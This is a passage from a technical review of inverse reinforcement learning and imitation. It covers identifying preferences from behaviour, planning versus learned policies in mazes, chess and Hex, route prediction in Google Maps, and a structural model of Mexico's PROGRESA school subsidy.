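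A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward function, and the designer needs to plan only once. But the average depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that an obvious choice, equal weight for all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies over others before anyone has seen any data. They instead limit the state values and the differences between action values, choosing the limits so that every policy gets equal weight in the original environment.

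With these weights, the average reward function only restates the expert's policy. If the expert always takes an optimal action, the reward in visited states is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, and the estimator gives every action $1/k$ in unvisited states. If the expert is soft-optimal and visits every state, the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

In the grid with the new wall, this brings back the original problem. Suppose the expert's recordings cover every cell, and staying at the goal also counts as copying the expert. A planner then earns the maximum of 1 per step by following the old policy table, so it sends the robot into the wall from the same 4,950 cells. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations gave a similar result. After they reversed the directions of the four moves in a 10 by 10 grid, their method still aimed to repeat the expert's recorded actions, although "right" now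 meant left.

So if the learner favours none of the reward functions compatible with the behaviour, the result is close to cloning that behaviour. To do better than cloning in a new environment, the learner needs extra information, such as the assumption that there is a single goal.

GenPQR, the method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, relies on an assumption such as "doing nothing always has reward 0". If that is wrong because doing nothing is worse in some states than in others, the learned reward will be off by a potential-based shaping term calculated from the old transitions. This error is harmless while the transitions stay the same, but if they change, it can lead the planner to choose the wrong actions, as in the jammed door example.

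### Mistakes or preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward function. With people, this is uncertain too. A driver who always takes the long way home may enjoy the view or may not know about the shortcut. A policy learner can copy the detour without knowing the reason for it, but a robot that is supposed to drive better than the driver, by the driver's own standards, has to work out which explanation is right.

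*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ contains all the person's rationality and biases, and turns the reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The paper assumes that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing the person in more environments can't help identify $R$.

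Even then, behaviour rules out no reward function. For any $R$, a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ fits the behaviour when paired with $R$. A robot acting on the person's behalf cannot guarantee a small loss by playing safe, because for every policy it could follow, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest loss that any policy could incur.

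Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. They show that at least four unwanted pairs do well by this measure:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows $\pi$ | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
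| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | Wants only to behave exactly like this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | Always does what they like least |
| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward function, negated | Wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and pursues it perversely |

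Suppose the shortest program for the driver's policy is a million bits long. Any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. That instruction might take 100 bits, so no such pair can be more than about 100 bits shorter than the policy's shortest program. The first three pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines, which might add 100 bits, so they are within about 200 bits of the simplest pair possible. The fourth pair differs from the sensible one only by two changes of sign.

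The size of these constants depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible pair, but the result holds for languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as "apply the planner" or "reverse the sign". Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores rewards takes barely longer to run than the policy.

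So far this shows that the unwanted pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is considerably more complicated, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to contain the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

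This part of the case is weaker. The policy also contains the effects of all these biases, so its shortest program is very long too. If the brain works by combining something like aims with something like a planner, the shortest program for the policy might contain the sensible pair. The first three pairs in the table would then include that whole program, making them slightly longer than the sensible pair. Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so 20 extra bits would reduce it by a factor of about a million.

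But an inference that depends on 20 bits in a million is fragile, since a different description language could change which description is shorter. The brain's shortest description may also have many parts that don't divide neatly into aims and errors. The conjecture remains open, but it seems unwise to rely on simplicity alone to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

### Ways to tell them apart

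The most common remedy is to assume that people are rational apart from random errors. This excludes the two perverse planners and one that ignores rewards. It doesn't exclude the driver who wants only to behave exactly as observed, because that driver is perfectly rational. So the learner also has to restrict the reward functions it considers, for example to those based on a few features such as time, distance and scenery.

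Assuming random errors also leads to wrong conclusions when errors are systematic. If the model assumes a mistake on one trip in ten, it assigns a probability of $10^{-100}$ to a driver missing the shortcut by mistake on 100 trips in a row, so the learner will conclude that the driver likes the long route. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that models particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers them together with the preferences, but this works only for biases that the researcher has thought of.

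A learner can also try to infer the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method by Shah and colleagues (2019) as a promising first try. It uses a flexible planner that starts close to rational, with random errors, and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another option is to train the planner on tasks where the reward is known. For instance, a researcher could pay drivers to reach an address as fast as possible and record which shortcuts they miss. The learner would then expect them to miss the same shortcuts on their own trips. The first method assumes that people are nearly rational to begin with, and the second assumes that their errors carry over to other tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and their theorem implies that choices alone can't confirm them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which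 suggests that they share many such assumptions.

Data on outcomes can also help determine rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes how separate records of states and results, such as patients' conditions and how they fared, can determine the average reward in each state. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding such records gave better reward estimates than using only behaviour and a reference action. The records replace the assumption that doing nothing is worth 0, but the researcher still has to assume that the recorded result is what the decision-maker cares about.

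Researchers can also look at how an agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action fits both reward functions, although they are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, reading its code could show which one she has, because one version computes the odds of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, while the other computes them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. But the reader would have to be sure that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability,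 and for a human Alice, someone would first have to find the corresponding variable in her brain.

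## Experiments in mazes and board games

In an artificial world, the experimenter writes the reward function and can therefore compute the best behaviour and measure how far each learner falls short of it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) used such worlds in *Learning from Demonstrations* to test whether inferring a reward function is worthwhile when a learner could copy the expert's policy directly.

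The experiments compared behavioural cloning with two inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL. Both methods infer a reward function without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function, and a planner then computes a policy from the inferred one. SCIRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It estimates how much of each feature the expert collects after each action, then looks for weights that give the expert's actions the highest weighted totals.

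Piot and colleagues first compared guarantees. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters, and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size. If runs start from the states the expert visits in the long run, the policy loses at most

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound for SCIRL has a similar term, multiplied by a factor that can be well above 1, and another term for errors in the estimated features. By this comparison, in the paper's words, "estimating a reward only adds errors". But the bounds are very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of 200, the largest possible difference in value between two policies.

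### Random worlds

Piot and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. The learners saw a single run of an optimal expert, 50 to 500 steps long. Their score was the share of the expert's reward that they lost, averaged over all starting states. In a second set of experiments, the transition probabilities changed after the demonstration, but each action could still lead to the same states as before.

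| Expert's reward function | Same environment | Changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random reward for every action in every state | Cloning did better as the run got longer | Cloning did better |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | IRL improved and cloning got slightly worse | With enough data, IRL did better than the expert's old policy |
| A random reward for each state, whatever the action | IRL did better | IRL did better than the expert's old policy, with less data |

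When every action has its own reward, the immediate reward largely determines which action is best. A wrong action then loses little reward, because the next state offers similar rewards. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method also has to estimate hundreds of unrelated reward values. When the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only because of where it leads, so one mistake can put the agent on a bad path.

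The right-hand column is the clearest experimental support so far for the claim that reward functions transfer. The IRL methods did better than the expert's old policy, which no method that only copies the expert could have done. They managed this even though behaviour in one environment leaves much of the reward function undetermined. However, the changes were mild. No action gained or lost a possible result, so nothing like the jammed corridor door could happen.

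The IRL methods also had more information, because their planner had every transition probability, including the new ones after the change. A typical world had about 2,000 of these, and the cloning method received none. The cloning method had no way to choose an action in a state that the expert's run had missed, whereas a planner can compute one from the rewards in other states. Piot and colleagues used an exact planner so that the results wouldn't depend on the quality of an approximate one. The experiment therefore measures the value of a learned reward function combined with a perfect model.

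### How the policy grows with the maze

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, studied why imitating an expert gets harder as the environment gets more complicated. They didn't use reward functions. They split the expert's policy into a model that predicts the expert's next state and an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads there from the current state. This is useful when there are many videos of experts but few records of their actions.

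The experiments used mazes of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50 cells, each with a fixed goal, and models were trained on part of each maze. A linear model with 20 parameters learned the inverse dynamics perfectly in all three. The task is easy because the expert never walks into a wall, so if the position changes by one cell to the right, the action was "right". A linear model of the policy didn't match the expert in any maze, however many examples it had. A network with about 41,000 parameters did match the expert, but it needed examples from a larger share of the maze than the inverse dynamics model, and the difference grew with maze size.

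In another experiment, the goal of the 10 by 10 maze changed from run to run. The policy had to take the goal as an input and needed more examples, while the inverse dynamics model did not need the goal. A third experiment used an open grid where the expert chose at random between two equally good moves. With few labelled examples, cloning did worse as the expert's choices became more random. The inverse dynamics model was hardly affected, because a step to the right looks the same whatever the reason for taking it.

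These comparisons favour the inverse dynamics model, because Morin and colleagues gave it the expert's true next state. In a maze, a table of next cells is as large as a table of moves, so the learner was given most of what makes the policy complicated. The results do show that the complexity comes from the routes, which depend on the maze and the goal, and hardly at all from the mechanics of moving. A planner with a map and a goal doesn't have to store the routes, but Morin and colleagues did not test such a planner.

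Labelling videos with a learned inverse dynamics model did far better than cloning in nine of 16 simple video games and made little or no difference in the other seven. The average advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with gravity, momentum or moving platforms.

### Chess without search

Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, and chess engines normally choose moves by searching ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an engine's skill a network can acquire without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program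 scores each legal move with the network and picks the one with the highest score, so it uses learned action values.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The largest network reached 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Stockfish rated 2711 in the same tournament, with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same time it had when producing the training labels. At that gap, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

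The program also consulted Stockfish when its top five moves all scored above 99%. This was because a network that keeps no record of its plan may switch between different ways of winning when several moves all seem certain to win, and never finish the game.

Computing the labels alone took the planner the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years. The network takes 57 milliseconds per position, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to examine every legal move for 50 milliseconds each. The network saves nearly 1.5 seconds per move, so it has to play about 520 million moves before the time saved equals the time spent on labels, even if we ignore its training and its weaker play.

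Ruoss and colleagues also compared different kinds of label, using a smaller network with 9 million parameters. With 40 million examples each, networks trained on state values and action values rated 264 and 252 points above one trained only to copy Stockfish's best move. This result is consistent with Feng and Zhong's theorem that optimal action values are never easier to compute than the optimal policy, because the theorem is about the size of the function, while the experiment measures what a network of fixed size learns from a given number of labels. A label such as "take the knight" identifies the best move but doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training a policy on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close much of the gap.

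More planning per label didn't help the small network. It solved 84.0% of the puzzles when Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each label, and 83.3% when Stockfish spent half a second.

### Planning inside and outside the network

Stronger networks have appeared since then. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider the released Chessformer network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero the strongest that plays without search. It learned to predict how often a tree search examined each move, so producing its training data also required planning. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

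Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because the ratings used to justify it come from fast online games or matches between programs, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. They also argue that copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. How often a search examines a move only roughly indicates which move is best for a player who won't search afterwards. Such a player also reaches positions that the searching player would have avoided, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

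The network was then trained by playing against itself without search, with rewards for game results. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another copy that trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore an unreliable measure of how well a policy plays whole games.

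"Without search" means only that the program around the network does no search, and the network itself may still do some planning. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence from Jenner and colleagues (2024) that one of Leela's networks looks ahead to future moves. They also cite Sandmann and colleagues (2025), who found that middle layers often identify the winning move in a puzzle before the last layer replaces it with a safer one.

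*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a network to predict the future course of the game as well as the next move. This network rated 653 points above one that predicted only the next move, and 542 above one that ran 100 simulations of tree search. But the tree search was weak, since it added only 111 points to the network it used. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 simulations added 566 points to an earlier Leela network and 693 to AlphaZero's.

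The strongest chess programs still use both planning and a learned policy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that its new design added over 100 Elo points to Leela with search switched on, and that versions of the engine have since beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

### Exchanging search for training

The same network can therefore play with a large search, a small one or none, and more training can make up for less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gives a fixed standard for comparison.

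Jones trained about 200 agents with the AlphaZero method, in which a tree search improves the moves that a network suggests and the network learns from the improved moves. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and compared them in about 700 million games. On the 9 by 9 board, he also varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much computing in training let an agent reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computing during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

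The rate gives a rule for dividing a computing budget. Let $C$ be the computing for training, $T$ the computing per move, and $N$ the number of moves the agent will ever play. Since $\log_{10} 15$ is about 1.18, agents of equal strength satisfy

$$T = k\,C^{-1.18}$$

for some constant $k$. The total, $C + NT$, is smallest when $C = 1.18\,NT$. The cheapest agent of a given strength thus uses slightly more computing for training than for all its later moves together. For a few games, it is cheaper to train briefly and search a lot; for millions of games, it is cheaper to train longer and search less.

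Jones had thought that play needed much less computation than training, so he was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve moves across the whole game. For the same reason, training is worth the computation only if the agent makes many decisions. Training here also includes planning, because every training game used a search of 64 positions per move.

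The computing needed for perfect play in Hex grew about sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 120,000-fold from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The number of possible arrangements of pieces and empty cells grows by a factor of about $10^{34}$ over the same range, so Hex on these boards is far easier than a count of positions would suggest.

The exchange rate may not hold outside Hex. Jones notes that the smooth trends in his results could be peculiar to that game. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), which covers language models, reports that no universal law yet relates performance to computing at decision time, partly because the methods differ so much.

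### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality (1995) gives a standard for comparing such programs. For a machine $M$ and a class of environments $E$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* \in \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run and $V$ is the expected utility of what the machine does when it runs program $l$. The utility function here belongs to whoever judges the result. The program itself may contain a utility function and a planner, a table of moves, or a network that nobody can easily interpret.

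Ruoss and colleagues' measurements show how the best choice depends on the time available:

| Program | Time per position | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy network only | 4 ms | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 57 ms | 2299 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 116 ms | 2858 |
| Stockfish, full time limit for each position | 1,501 ms | 2935 |

(They measured the times on opening positions and with a newer processor than they used for the tournament, so the two columns match only roughly.)

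Of these programs, only the policy network is fast enough to choose a move every 5 milliseconds, as a drone's flight controller must. Adding a search to a network of the same kind gains 566 points when 120 milliseconds are available. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test a shorter Stockfish search, which might beat the policy network even at 5 milliseconds.

Bounded optimality ranks finished programs without counting the computation needed to find them. It therefore leaves out the 24 years of processor time used to produce the chess labels. A designer who has to supply that processor time may reasonably choose a program that is worse at run time.

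### Known rules, exact rewards and cheap data

Planners have an unusual advantage in board games because a program can work out the exact result of any move without making it. A robot planning in a kitchen has to learn a model of the kitchen, and it may choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

The rules also stay the same when the starting position changes. Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in this version. A search program can still apply the rules, although its learned evaluations may also get worse.

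Rewards are equally clear, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The chess and Hex experiments therefore don't test whether a learner can infer what a player wants. Piot and colleagues tested this, but with experts who maximised one fixed reward function without mistakes.

Labels that are easy to produce matter most for the chess results. A person who spent 10 seconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates would need over 4,800 years. Records of human games are plentiful, but they contain only one move per position, often a poor one, and a model that predicts people's moves has to reproduce their mistakes too.

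## Predicting human choices in chess, on the road and in household decisions

A chess engine that searches for the best move may be a poor model of a human player, because people make mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from Lichess, a chess website.

Maia is a set of chess policy networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900 (the average on Lichess was 1525). Each network was trained on 12 million games and predicts the move that a player in its band is most likely to make in a given position, without searching ahead. Each was tested on about 500,000 positions from other games, excluding opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

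The table shows the band in which each program did best, and how often it named the move that the player actually made:

| Program | Best band | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Leela, weaker version | 1400 | 40.2% |
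| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |

Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That equals the best result of any engine. Weakening the engines didn't make them play more like humans. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish was usually a better predictor than the weaker versions, although it plays far better than those players do.

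The engines were at a disadvantage because nobody had fitted them to human games. Their results show that human play isn't simply engine play with less search, but not that a fitted policy beats a fitted utility function combined with a planner. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg came closer to that comparison when they added a small tree search to Maia, with 10 simulations per move, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

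### Search that stays close to human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can improve predictions if it stays close enough to the human policy. They used the Maia networks, which estimate the result of the game as well as the next move, and ran 50 simulations per move. The search then approximately finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises

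$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $Q$ is the search's estimate of how well each move will turn out, $\tau$ is Maia's prediction without search, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly Maia's prediction constrains the search.

Suppose Maia gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search estimates that B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined prediction is still A, with a probability of 58%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prediction changes to B, with a probability of 63%.

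Jacob and colleagues varied a constant in the search rule that has the same effect as $\lambda$. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less:

| Players' rating | No search | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

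At each group's best setting, search adds 0.2 points for the weakest group and 1.1 for the strongest. The strongest group's best setting also gives the search more freedom. Both results fit the idea that better players look further ahead. At the loosest setting, search makes predictions worse for all three groups, which may explain the drop that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found.

These gains in predicting human moves are small for 50 simulations per move, but search has a much larger effect on who wins. Jacob and colleagues point out that Maia 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. A program can predict most moves correctly and still lose because of a few bad mistakes. With some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against plain Maia and also predicted human moves better.

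The chess program Allie adjusts how much it searches based on the position. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that in online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's skill differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 rating points.

### Newer chess models

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one model for all skill levels. Its successor, Maia-3, uses the Chessformer design that also strengthened the Leela engine. Monroe and colleagues compared these models on the same 884,049 positions:

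| Model | Parameters | Search | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest to the player's rating) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

For predicting typical players' moves, a better policy network has so far helped more than search. Search added only 0.2 points to Allie, while the large Maia-3 beat Allie with search by 1.2 points, using less than a quarter of the parameters.

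Part of the improvement comes from information that a perfect player wouldn't need. The current position, together with a few facts such as castling rights, is enough to determine the best move. But Monroe and colleagues found that their networks predicted people substantially better when they also saw the previous seven positions. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports that knowing the last 20 moves added 5.2 points to a smaller model's accuracy, and that the time control and the clock added another 2.4. (Otter's overall accuracy was 55.2%, but on slower games, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.)

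A model that explains moves as attempts to win would have to account for these effects in its planner, for instance by assuming that players stick to earlier plans or search less when time is short. A policy network can learn such habits from examples without anyone describing them.

The evidence that adding an engine improves predictions of human moves is clearest for the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Comparisons with and without Stockfish's evaluations indicate that the evaluations produced the gain. They helped most when the move Maia-3 ranked first had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

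The fit improved by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. This is weak evidence about how much these players calculate, because most of their positions had no engine evaluations. In this range, Carlson computed evaluations only for slower games, which make up about 6% of the moves by players above 2500. Above 2800, every position had evaluations, and the improvement grew from 4% to 22% as ratings rose.

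Undetected engine use could also explain the result in the highest band. Before filtering, at least 76% of the moves in that band came from declared computer accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, leaving 105 players in the test for this band, but any remaining players who secretly used an engine would also make Stockfish's evaluations look useful. The study is a single-author preprint, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

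### Routes on Google Maps

In chess, researchers can assume that players want to win. Drivers' aims are less obvious, since drivers may care about time, distance, hills, scenery or the state of the road. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function for route choices from about 110 million trips. To their knowledge, this is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting.

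Barnes and colleagues model route choice as a Markov decision process with 200 million states, each a road segment, and the actions are turns onto the next segment. Every move has a reward of zero or less, and the trip ends at the destination. Since each destination creates a slightly different planning problem, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have to solve a very large number of them. They divided the world into regions with separate reward functions and simplified the road network, but planning was still the main difficulty.

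They therefore developed Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which assumes that drivers weigh up many options for the next stretch of road and consider only the best route after that. For each recorded trip, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the best route to the destination from every segment under the current rewards, using a fast shortest-path search. The total reward of that route is $v_0(s)$.
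2. It repeats the following update $H$ times, where $s'$ is the segment that turn $a$ leads to:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad v_h(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)}$$

3. It gives each turn a probability proportional to $e^{Q_H(s,a)}$.
4. From each point on the recorded trip, it simulates drivers who choose turns with these probabilities for $H$ steps and then take the best route.
5. It also simulates drivers who first make the turn that the real driver made and then continue in the same way. It raises the rewards of moves that are more common among these drivers than among those in step 4, and lowers the rewards of moves that are less common.

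$H$ counts only the steps with random choices, since the simulated trip always continues to the destination. Suppose a left turn leads to one route with a total reward of −10, while a right turn leads to a junction with two routes, each with a total of −11. With $H = 0$, the simulated driver always turns left. With $H = 1$, only the best route after each turn counts, so the driver turns left with probability 73%. With $H = 2$, both routes on the right count, so the probability of turning left falls to 58%.

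Larger values of $H$ take more computation because the update in step 2 runs more often and the random part of each simulated trip is longer. With no limit on $H$, the algorithm becomes maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that considers every possible route. An earlier version of the paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), reports that $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the standard method. The average car trip in the data has about 100 segments, so most of it uses the planning that takes less computation. Training the final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

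### What the 16 to 24% gain measures

Barnes and colleagues count a route as correct only if it matches the recorded trip exactly. They tested several reward functions in nine cities:

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | None learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | None learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
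| RHIP, weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate number for each connection between segments | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, both of the last two combined | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The worldwide model matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties, a relative improvement of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, and seems to come from the nine cities, since worldwide data were not available for two-wheelers. Gains for driving ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

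The older system also had a cost function and a route planner, so the gain shows the value of learning a reward function instead of tuning one by hand. It provides no evidence about whether reward functions predict drivers better than policies do. None of the results tables includes behavioural cloning.

Barnes and colleagues rejected cloning for reasons of size and speed. A policy for driving to any destination depends on the destination, so a table would need an entry for every pair of segment and destination, which is $4 \times 10^{16}$ entries for 200 million segments. The training trips contain about 11 billion turns, so they could cover at most one entry in 3.6 million. The average segment appears about 55 times in these trips, which makes it much easier to learn one reward per connection.

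This is a good argument against a table, but a neural network could take the destination as an input and generalise between similar trips. Barnes and colleagues also cite the result that a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the trip length, although later work by Foster and colleagues shows that this isn't true in general. Without an experiment, we can't tell whether such a network would match more or fewer trips.

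The reward function has a more definite advantage in speed. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google can compute all the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast graph search. A policy network would have to run again for every segment of every requested route.

The best reward function, however, had more parameters than there were road segments, and the model with only 3,900 parameters achieved just over a third of its improvement for cars. Some of the learned parameters also corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that road, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. If the owner starts locking the gate, the bonus will send drivers to a closed road.

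The models also transferred better between destinations than between regions. Predictions got worse when Barnes and colleagues used one region's reward function in another. This could be because drivers in different regions want different things, or because the features capture local road conditions badly.

Another limitation is that the recordings come from people who were navigating with Google Maps. Many probably followed the suggested route, so the data may partly reflect how the old planner ranked routes. Barnes also reports improvements in live tests, where this is less of a problem because users received the new routes.

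### A school subsidy in Mexico

A new destination changes the planning problem, but the roads and the driver's preferences can stay the same. Governments often need to predict how people will react to something none of them has experienced, which is the kind of problem Robert Lucas had in mind.

The Mexican programme PROGRESA paid families to send their children to school. It allowed an unusually good test of a model's predictions because a randomised trial compared villages with and without the payments. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from before the programme began. They then used the model to predict the programme's effects and compared the predictions with the trial's results.

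The model could estimate the effect of a subsidy from data that included no subsidies, because school already had a price. A child who goes to school can't earn a full wage, and children's wages differ between villages, so the price of school does too.

As a simplified example, suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos a month, and its child could earn 300 by working. With a subsidy of 100 pesos for attending school, the family would have 1,100 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A family with an income of 1,100 pesos and a child's wage of 200 faces the same choice without a subsidy. If the two families are otherwise alike, and care only about money and schooling, the second family's behaviour predicts what the first will choose with the subsidy.

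Parents' decisions also depend on what they expect in the future. They may keep a child in school this year because they expect payments next year, or consider the subsidy when deciding whether to have another child. A utility function and a planner are useful here because the researcher can change the payments and recompute the whole sequence of decisions.

Wolpin and Todd report that the predicted effects "track the experimental results". They also used the model to look for a better subsidy, and found a payment schedule that they predicted would increase average schooling more at a similar cost. The trial did not test that schedule, so this prediction depends entirely on the model.

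The test is impressive because the model had to predict the effect of a policy absent from its data. However, the test wasn't blind, because the researchers had the results of the trial as well as the data for fitting the model. A model can also predict the effect of one subsidy correctly for the wrong reasons and then fail on a different one.

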